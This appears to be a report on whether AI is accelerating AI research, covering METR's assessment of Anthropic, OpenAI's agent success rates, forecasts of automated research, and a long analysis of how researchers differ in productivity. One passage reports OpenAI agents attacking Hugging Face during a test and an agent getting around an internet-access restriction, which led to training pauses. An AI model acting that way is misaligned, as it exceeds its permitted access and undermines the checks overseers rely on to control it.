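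METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. These views are partly compatible, because higher spending can also go to staff and to computing for experiments, neither of which counts as training compute.

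Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. There is good evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster than it used to, and fairly good evidence that AI is part of the reason, but this does not show that progress has doubled across the whole industry.

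### How much research AI can do

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. According to METR, a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 understated how fast progress was accelerating (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). By early November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's central estimate of the speedup is 1.9, with a lower bound of 1.5, so its data cannot show whether the threshold has been met.

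Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, also argues that doubling the rate of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

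$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour, a figure she calls very uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar answer, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But METR considers such polls very weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The polls therefore do little to confirm Cotra's model. Her result is also sensitive to the assumption that labour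 and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, the first step would require only about three to five times the labour.

OpenAI publishes more direct measurements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, estimated how often agents completed real research tasks without help.

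| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete around a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This supports the view that time horizons are growing quickly in real work as well as on METR's tests, although OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

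Performance is much lower than on METR's tests. In October, OpenAI's agents failed on slightly more than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, months after METR had measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model. Success also varied by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

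Most of the important ideas still come from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra's initial training, though AI helped carry out the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in the same group said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Other groups attributed every idea to people. Researchers also said agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking, although one had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

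Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar account in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He agrees with METR that AI is speeding up research, and notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In Bostrom's terms, AI already supplies some of the optimization power, but neither company has reached crossover.

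### Slowing down by choice

Companies can also decide to go more slowly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September it stopped training its most capable models with tools after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not.

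These pauses show that a company can stop training when it is worried enough, but not that the industry can stay at a slower pace for long. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite its pauses, and Anthropic finished training another model around the time of Amodei's appeal, or soon after. A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. Slowing AI by years would take a much broader and longer-lasting agreement than anything companies tried in 2026.

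The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment work also rose by 77% between January and September. Some of the people doing this work were new to the company, but others had moved from other research. Those moves would slow the growth of AI's abilities a little, even when no training was on hold.

### From ordinary ability to the best

The time AI takes to go from ordinary to outstanding human performance affects how much warning people get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, expected this time to be short. He argued that all people share the same basic brain design, so the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. A steadily improving AI would then take a long time to reach the human range but pass through it quickly.

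However, histories of particular tasks by the research group AI Impacts show that chess programs took roughly 50 years to go from beginner level to reliably beating the best players, and Go programs took more than 30. Image recognition programs went from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

These cases are good evidence that the human range can be wide. But the time needed to cross it also depends on the pace of progress, and early chess researchers had slow computers and little money. Chess programs were built for a single task, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence. A general system might improve at many tasks at once, so the history of chess is a weak guide to how long that system would take.

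Recent systems have moved through parts of the range much faster. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a standard set by human experts. Epoch AI reports that the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, though the later score covers only five of the problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to about 41% in roughly the same period. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

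AI systems have had less success improving on the best human work in open-ended research. METR gave six models up to \$10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a version that volunteers had already highly optimised. Only two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR's estimates of the budget above which people would achieve more than AI for the same money ranged from \$0 to \$3,300. The contest's organiser considered about 70% of the AI's ideas usable, but thought many were not very original. The experiment did not include the newest models, so the results may already be out of date.

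AI can now go from below expert level to above it in a year or two on tasks that a computer can score. No comparable record exists for research taste, partly because nobody has a good test of it. A system might pass most researchers quickly and then take much longer to match the few who choose the best questions.

### When AI might automate research

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do research, or match human experts, range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes several milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An Automated Coder can replace all the programmers on an AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human researcher's research taste and fully automate AI research. Artificial superintelligence surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the typical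 professional at virtually all mental tasks.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a median of mid-2032 for the first milestone, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. He gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three years. The table compares his forecast with others.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 |
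| 421 people in a survey by the AI Digest | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Half expected it by 2030 |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | AI that replaces an AI project's programmers | Median mid-2032 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | AI that passes a long conversation test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
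| AI academics, 2023 | Two definitions of human-level AI | Median 2047 or 2116 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than Metaculus users, even though the institute's milestone excludes physical work and the Metaculus milestone includes some. The institute's panel has also underestimated AI progress. Its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is one small test, on which 33% means solving 5 of 15 problems. But in an earlier study by the institute, experts and skilled forecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests.

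People who follow AI closely were better at predicting test scores. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey came close on four of five benchmarks for 2025, but they expected the leading companies' annual revenue to reach \$16 billion, when it actually reached \$30.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Accuracy in predicting test scores is therefore little help in judging who is right about when such machines will arrive, because people who predict the same scores can still disagree about what those scores imply.

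The METR investigation has led some forecasters to expect automation much sooner. Cotra says a simple extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic would lead to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume no new obstacle appears. METR found no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and is not confident in that conclusion.

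There are several reasons to expect a longer wait. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips, electricity and staff at the present rate forever. They may also run short of useful data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Futures Model, is sceptical of most claims about the limits of current methods, but he finds it plausible that today's systems are not good enough at learning continuously from experience or from small amounts of data. If research requires either ability, systems could keep improving on tests for years without any of them becoming an automated researcher.

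Naam's data from inside the companies are the strongest evidence. He estimates that AI can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on the Epoch index and METR's tests imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap exists because the companies' researchers know their own work well, and an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors would. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves the forecast horizons three or four times as long as Naam's estimates. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

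The size of the gap matters less than how fast it is changing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in less than two years at one doubling every 4.3 months. If reliable performance on real tasks is growing much more slowly than test scores, as Naam believes, closing the gap could take far longer. His evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company, and researchers may have started giving their agents harder work during that time. The evidence is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates, but four months is too short a period to support a forecast of decades.

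## How much researchers differ in what they achieve

A smarter person or a better AI system adds more to research if small differences in ability lead to large differences in achievement. Existing researchers provide the only direct evidence on this. They differ enormously in how much they publish and how often others cite them, but ability accounts for only part of the difference.

### Papers and multiplied skills

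In the 1920s, the statistician Alfred Lotka noticed that the number of authors who publish $n$ papers in a field is roughly proportional to $1/n^2$. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If nobody wrote more than ten papers, the most productive tenth of authors would write about a third of the total. The exponent varies between disciplines, so Lotka's law is a rule of thumb.

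Lotka's law leaves out people who publish nothing. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, looked at everyone on the staff of large laboratories. Some published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider range than people show in running or talking. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's data. Over four years, more than a third of the staff published nothing, and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. (Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize for the transistor, later promoted eugenics. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a commentary on the paper, finds roots of those views in it, but the publication counts don't depend on them.)

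Shockley found that the logarithm of a person's publication rate roughly follows a bell curve, which means the rate itself is roughly lognormal. Each standard deviation (SD) above the median therefore multiplies output by about the same factor. If someone 1 SD above the median publishes three times as much as the median, someone 2 SDs above publishes nine times as much.

His explanation was that publishing a paper takes several separate skills, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up, and that the effects of these skills multiply. *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* (Montroll and Shlesinger, 1982) showed mathematically that a task with many independent steps leads to a lognormal distribution. If a paper takes eight skills and one researcher is 50% better than another at each, the better one will publish nearly 26 times as much ($1.5^8$).

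The same thing happens across a population. Suppose the eight skills are independent, and a person at the 99th percentile of any one skill has 2.3 times the median level. A person at the 99th percentile of the product has ten times the median. Real skills are probably not independent, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and this widens the spread of the product. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of skills, the 99th percentile would be nearly 60 times the median.

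If Shockley was right, a treatment that raised all eight skills by 10% would more than double a researcher's output, but raising just one skill by 10% would increase output by only 10%. Higher intelligence would probably help with several of the skills but do little for others, such as the determination to finish.

Multiplication doesn't always produce large differences, though. If output were the product of two independent factors, each with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, the top 1% of people would produce less than 2% of the total. The size of the differences depends on how many factors there are and how much people vary in each.

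### The share of the top performers

In a lognormal distribution, one number determines how unequal output is. This is $\sigma$, the SD of the natural logarithm of output. The share of all output that comes from the top fraction $p$ of people is

$$\text{share} = \Phi(\sigma - z)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The top fraction begins $z$ SDs above the mean, where $z$ is 2.33 for the top 1% and 1.28 for the top 10%. The formula works because weighting people by their output moves the bell curve of log output up by $\sigma$ SDs without changing its width. The top fraction then begins only $z - \sigma$ SDs above the new mean.

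If $\sigma$ is 1, the top 1% produce $\Phi(-1.33)$, or about 9%, of the total, and the top 10% produce $\Phi(-0.28)$, or about 39%. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, the shares rise to 20% and 59%.

| $\sigma$ | 99th percentile compared with the median | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3% | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 10 times | 9% | 39% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 33 times | 20% | 59% | 7% |
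| 2 | 105 times | 37% | 76% | 2% |

Shockley's fifty-fold differences are unsurprising on this scale. With a $\sigma$ of 1, someone about 2 SDs above the median achieves about fifty times as much as someone about 2 SDs below it.

Output varies much less between workers in jobs such as cook or mail carrier. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), an informal review of the research, reports that the top 1% of workers in such jobs account for 3 to 3.7% of output. That is close to the first row of the table, although performance in those jobs seems to follow a bell curve. In the most unequal fields it covers, the top 1% accounted for more than 80% of output.

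Lotka's law is a power law, and power laws are hard to tell apart from lognormal distributions. Montroll and Shlesinger showed that a lognormal distribution with a large spread looks like a simple power law over a wide range. *Leaky Pipelines*, a collection of work on multiplied abilities, notes that people who fit power laws to data don't always check carefully whether a lognormal would fit better. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of Daniel and Todd's review, says that, if anything, a lognormal usually fits better.

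The choice between a power law and a lognormal distribution matters most for the most productive researchers. Under an exact $1/n^2$ law, authors with 100 to 1,000 papers would together write about as many as authors with 10 to 100, and each further tenfold range would add the same amount. Under a lognormal distribution, authors above some level of output are too rare to add much to the total. Someone who assumed a power law would therefore expect far more from a few extraordinary minds.

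### Luck, reputation and teams

Citations can make differences in ability look larger than they are. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. A paper with many citations appears in many reference lists, so scientists are more likely to cite it too. In this model, a few papers become famous even if all papers are equally good. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage.

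Cumulative advantage affects people as well as papers. Early success can bring a scientist funding, staff and better collaborators, which lead to more papers. If the head of a laboratory is named on everything that ten people write, the head's publication count reflects the size of the team as much as the head's own productivity. Fields also differ in how many references a normal paper includes, so differences in citation counts between fields partly reflect these habits.

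This makes it hard to test Shockley's explanation from the shape of the curve. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* links lognormal output to "proportionate differentiation", in which each person's accumulated output grows in proportion to its size, at a rate that varies from person to person. Reputations that grow this way could therefore produce the same curve as skills that multiply together.

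### Random timing and a stable individual factor

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people by following 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues could explain this entirely by how many papers physicists wrote each year. The typical ages of discovery discussed earlier may therefore partly reflect when scientists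 publish most, not when they are at their best.

If impact were pure luck, physicists with equally many papers would have similar records. In fact their records differed greatly, so Sinatra and colleagues gave each scientist $i$ a personal factor $Q_i$:

$$\text{impact of a paper} = Q_i \times p$$

Here $p$ is the luck of each project, which has the same distribution for everyone in the model. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had $Q$ values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. A physicist with a $Q$ of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, while one with a $Q$ of 10 can expect 250. If both wrote twice as many papers, the first could expect only seven more citations for their best paper, and the second more than 50.

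$Q$ was also stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the values from the first and second halves of their output differed by no more than chance would explain. $Q$ was a better guide to who had won a Nobel Prize than total citations, and the number of papers was the worst. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies this account by allowing a scientist's level to rise during a hot streak.

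Even so, luck accounted for most of the variation between papers. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of $p$ was 0.93 and that of $Q$ was 0.21, so $Q$ explained about 18% of the total. For $Q$ alone, $\sigma$ is 0.46. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the tenth of physicists with the highest $Q$ would get about a fifth of all citations. Including differences in the number of papers raises $\sigma$ to 0.85 and the top tenth's expected share to a third.

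Luck looks less important in a larger sample. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists and attributed 52% to 56% of the variance to luck, depending on the field. The estimate for the 2,887 physicists may be higher partly because they had all stayed in research for decades. People with a low $Q$ are more likely to leave, so those who remain differ less in $Q$.

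$Q$ does not measure intelligence. Sinatra and colleagues found no simple explanation for the differences in $Q$, and they suggest that education, employer and field may all contribute. The model also can't separate research taste from skill at carrying out a project. It assumes that everyone draws projects from the same distribution, so a scientist who consistently chose better projects would receive a higher $Q$.

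*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* goes further and argues that an improved version of the random citation model can explain the same data without any differences in talent. Citation records can't easily settle that dispute, because they only show what happened after a scientist began to publish. Measurements of ability taken before a scientist's career began are better evidence.

### Achieved and predictable performance

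Daniel and Todd distinguish what people achieve from what anyone could have predicted beforehand. A lottery has a few huge winners, but every ticket has the same chance of winning. If research worked like that, finding or creating more able researchers would make no difference.

The share formula can be adapted to show how much of the inequality is predictable. Suppose a test has a correlation of $r$ with the logarithm of later output, and both follow bell curves. The predictable part of the spread is $r\sigma$, so the people with the best test scores produce

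$$\text{share} = \Phi(r\sigma - z)$$

Much of the best researchers' apparent advantage disappears when someone has to identify them in advance. With a $\sigma$ of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the top 1% on the test produce 3% of the output, and the top 10% produce 22%. When researchers are instead ranked by what they actually achieved, the top 1% produce 9% and the top 10% produce 39%.

80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th percentile of a field like research to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output. Under the same assumptions, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile on the test raises expected output by only about 50%. If the test predicted output perfectly, the same move would multiply expected output by only 2.2. An increase of several times would therefore require both good prediction and a wider spread in output, with a $\sigma$ above 1.

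Daniel and Todd still consider science the clearest case in which large differences are partly predictable, because past citations predict later citations and prizes. But the review left them a little less confident that predictable differences of this size are common in other fields.

People can sometimes predict the value of a project too. A commenter on their post described a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Commercial success differs from scientific importance, but the result suggests that people can have real and useful skill at judging projects.

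### Test scores within the top 1%

Most tests are too easy to distinguish between very able children, so the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth used a college entrance exam. Even the top 1% covers a wide range of ability, since it begins at an IQ of about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 begins at about 156.

As earlier sections described, differences within that range predicted later careers, and the most able 1 in 10,000 were far more likely than other people to pursue doctorates. But few of them were tenured professors by 40, so even a very high score doesn't guarantee a research career.

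Data on inventors show a similar pattern over a wider range of ability. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) cites a study by Aghion and colleagues that used test scores from Finnish army recruits. Being in the top 10% for IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1%. If that means a chance of 3 to 4%, the top tenth would supply 30 to 40% of inventors, and most would still come from the other nine tenths.

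### Mathematical Olympiad scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for high-school students, provides some of the best evidence on the most able young people. It has six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, whether or not they became mathematicians. They matched the competitors to records of doctorates, publications and prizes, and compared people from the same country and year.

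Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. A student who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher could expect about 1.3 times the publications and 1.6 times the citations, and was 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate. The average chance was 22%. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictors.

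These effects are large even among people whom national contests had already selected, so they strengthen the earlier evidence against an ability threshold. They also avoid the main weakness of citation records, because the competitors took the test before they had any scientific reputation.

The gap was widest for the greatest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule compared medallists who went on to earn doctorates with about 89,000 other new PhDs in mathematics. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely as a PhD graduate from a top ten department to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Only about nine of the 4,710 competitors won one, so the multiple is uncertain. The Fields Medal also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who develop early.

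Agarwal and colleagues later checked the result with 126 major prizes in science, mathematics and engineering, not all of which have such a limit. About one in 56 gold medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad had won one of these prizes, about 15 times the rate among Caltech graduates (one in 862), the most successful university alumni in the comparison. Competitors from the physics, chemistry, biology, informatics and mathematics Olympiads together won 5% of the prizes awarded from 2010 to 2023. No biology Olympiad competitors won a prize and only one chemistry competitor did, so success in a school competition isn't equally informative in every field.

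An Olympiad score measures more than natural ability, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a score comes from practice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether success in a competition in itself helps a person's later career.

Opportunity matters too. Among people with the same score, those from low-income countries wrote 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Some people from low-income countries may have chosen better-paid work, and others may have trained harder for the contest and so had less ability than others with the same score. But the difference is at least about as large as the effect of 1 SD in the scores, which suggests that an enhanced person without good schooling or a research job would achieve far less than their ability allowed.

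### Selection among working scientists

Studies of working scientists alone can understate how much intelligence matters, because scientists vary much less in IQ than the whole population does. Agarwal and Gaule mention reports that physicists with PhDs have an average IQ of around 140, a level that roughly one person in 260 reaches. If IQ had a correlation of 0.5 with log output in the population, and scientists' IQs had half the normal SD, the correlation among scientists would be only 0.28, even though each IQ point would matter just as much.

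The way scientists are selected can hide even more of the effect of ability. Getting a research job takes persistence, interest and luck as well as ability. A researcher with a modest score probably has more persistence, interest or luck than a higher-scoring colleague, so the two achieve similar results. In the general population, the same difference in scores might go with a bigger difference in achievement.

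Other biases work in the opposite direction. Children with high scores often have richer parents and better schools, which would help them whatever their ability. Agarwal and Gaule cite research by Bell and colleagues showing that American children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Some of the link between scores and achievement therefore comes from advantages that a genetic change or a drug would not provide.

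### Beyond the existing range

All these studies describe people who already exist. Olympiad scores can't distinguish between two students who both get 42 out of 42, let alone measure the people 7 SDs above the mean whom tsvibt hopes to create. Any estimate of what such people would achieve has to extrapolate well past the data.

The estimated gain in output depends heavily on the assumed curve relating ability to output. If ability causes the differences it predicts, a gain of $d$ SDs multiplies expected output by $e^{r\sigma d}$. With a $\sigma$ of 1, a gain of 1 SD gives a factor of 1.6 if $r$ is 0.5, and 1.3 if $r$ is 0.3. Telling these apart would take good data, but for a gain of 7 SDs, the same values of $r$ give factors of 33 and 8. Both could be too high if experiments or equipment limit what one person can do, or too low if people enhanced this much could find ideas that nobody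 else would.

Citations also measure a researcher's standing relative to others. If every scientist became twice as able, they could make many more discoveries without the average paper receiving any more citations. The leading scientist in a field may also get most of the credit for a result that the next best would have found soon afterwards. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post doubted that someone with 1,000 times the citations deserves 1,000 times the funding, because a slightly less able scientist's work is probably not much worse.

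## Whether the best minds or the total supply of ability drives discovery

The benefit of making researchers more able depends on how their contributions combine. In the sum model, progress is the total of what everyone contributes, so raising anyone's ability helps. In the best-mind model, progress on a problem depends only on the most able person working on it, because everyone else can use the answer once that person has found it. In the threshold model, a problem requires a minimum level of ability. People below that level make no progress, however many try, while everyone above it contributes.

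Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers whose ability follows a bell curve. One treatment raises everyone's ability by 0.1 SDs, or 1.5 IQ points. Another raises the ability of 100 researchers, chosen at random, by 3 SDs. The table compares the results, assuming for the sum model that each extra SD multiplies a person's output by about 1.6, one of the values from the previous section.

| Model | Everyone gains 0.1 SDs | 100 people gain 3 SDs |
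|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total output rises by 5% | Total output rises by 3.5% |
| Best mind | The best person goes from 3.9 to 4.0 SDs above average | The best person goes from 3.9 to 5.5 |
| Threshold at 1 SD | 254 more people can contribute | 82 more |
| Threshold at 4 SDs | 0.2 more people, on average | 16 more |

The small gain for everyone is slightly better in the sum model, while the large gain for a few is far better in the best-mind model. The threshold model can favour either treatment, depending on how hard the problem is.

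### A 1% gain for every scientist

Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, relies on the sum model. He imagines a cheap, safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in one person, but he calculates that if all the world's 10 million scientists took the drug, science would speed up by about as much as if 100,000 more scientists joined them. He thinks even Einstein or Darwin at his peak could not have had such a large effect. A great discovery mostly helps one field (general relativity is of little use to a geneticist), whereas scientists in every field would benefit from thinking better.

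The figure of 100,000 assumes that output is proportional to ability. This is hard to check because no existing scale gives "1% more ability" a definite meaning. If it means one more IQ point, the curve used in the table gives 3.4% more output, equivalent to 340,000 extra scientists. If it means a 1% improvement in each of the eight skills multiplied together in Shockley's explanation, output rises by 8.3%, equivalent to 830,000. If it means thinking 1% faster, and thinking takes up 30% of a scientist's working time, the gain is about 0.3%, or 30,000 scientists.

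The drug looks very valuable on all these readings, and unlike the extra scientists, it would need no new laboratories or salaries. The more important assumption is that people's contributions add up. If a few people make the discoveries that matter most, Bostrom's comparison with Einstein fails.

### The best of many people

If only the best mind matters, adding people to a field helps very little. The table shows how far above average the most able of $n$ randomly chosen people would be. It uses $E_n$, the same quantity used to calculate the gain from choosing the best of $n$ embryos.

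| Number of people | Expected best, in SDs above the mean |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 100 million | 5.7 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 |

Going from 10,000 people to a million raises the expected ability of the most able person by 1 SD. Enhancing everyone in the original 10,000 by 1 SD would do the same, so in this model 1 SD of enhancement is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in people. The multiple is higher for larger groups. Starting from a million people, matching a 1 SD enhancement would take about 250 times as many.

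This changes how Bostrom's drug compares with hiring. If the drug added one IQ point, giving it to 10 million scientists would raise the expected IQ of the best one by as much as adding about 4.5 million scientists. The gain is still only one IQ point, but matching it takes so many people because each extra person raises the expected highest IQ very little.

Enhancement also has to be large if only a few people receive it. If 100 random people each gained 1 SD, the best of them would be 3.5 SDs above the mean, still below the 3.9 expected for the best of 10,000 untreated people. Matching that would take a gain of about 1.3 SDs. Today's embryo selection offers less than half an SD, so a small number of selected children would rarely include the best mind in a large field. With a gain of 3 SDs, the best of the 100 would reach 5.5, a level that would otherwise require a search through more than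 30 million people.

These numbers depend on simplifying assumptions. Working scientists are not a random sample, and the most able person may choose another career or another problem. Dividing a million people among 100 specialities leaves only 10,000 in each, so the best person in a speciality would be at 3.9 SDs, not 4.9. The bell curve also may not accurately describe how common such extreme ability is.

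### Do average scientists matter?

The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people. Cole and Cole tested this idea on physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). According to the blog Nintil, they took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose earlier work it cited. Members of the nine leading departments made up 21% of physicists but received 60% of the citations. Physicists with at least one award or honour made up 26% and received 70%. Less important papers also relied heavily on work by the elite.

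Cole and Cole concluded that a small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build, and asked whether physics could advance as fast with far fewer people. Although about 15 to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, they argued that many other people could have done that work, while a physicist like Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace.

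The sum model explains the citation figures just as well as the best-mind model does. If output follows a lognormal curve with a $\sigma$ of 1, the most productive 21% of researchers produce 58% of the total and the top 26% produce 64%. Adding up unequal contributions is therefore enough to produce shares close to those Cole and Cole found. The data count against the idea that everyone contributes equally, but they cannot show that the less productive researchers are unnecessary.

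A much larger study found the same concentration. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) examined about 870,000 papers from 2003 and the work they cited. In all four broad fields, papers in the top 1% for citations drew more heavily on earlier top-1% papers than less-cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

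Because authors might cite famous papers out of habit, Bornmann and colleagues looked separately at references to papers from 2002, which had not had time to become famous, and found almost the same pattern. But the top papers also cited a good deal of medium-impact work, and nobody knows whether their research could have been done without it. Reference lists also leave out technicians and many other people whose help makes an experiment possible.

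Critics also argue that scientists fail to cite much of what influences them. If an author cites one paper that brings together ten earlier results, those ten get no credit. Nintil replies that uncited influences may be even more concentrated in a few works than cited ones. For example, biologists constantly use PCR, a method for copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it. This reply is plausible for widely used methods, but less so for the many small measurements that a summary paper draws on.

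Changes in the number of scientists provide a better test of whether numbers matter. American physics departments hired many more assistant professors in the early 1960s, then sharply fewer. *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) compared the people hired each year between 1963 and 1975. The share who published something that was cited within three years of their appointment stayed roughly constant, whereas it should have been lower during the boom if the extra hires had been weaker physicists. The number of contributors therefore rose and fell roughly in proportion to hiring. Cole, who had also worked on the 1972 study, withdrew its suggestion that science could shrink without slowing down.

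One citation in three years is a low standard, though, and 45% of the physicists hired from 1963 to 1965 received none in 11 years. The result shows that physics had not run out of capable recruits, but it is little evidence of where the greatest discoveries come from. Even in the best-mind model, hiring more people would be worthwhile if nobody could identify the best in advance.

### Would someone else have found it?

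Scientists and inventors often reach the same result independently. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 such cases in 1922, and that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton noted that people had also discovered this pattern independently many times.

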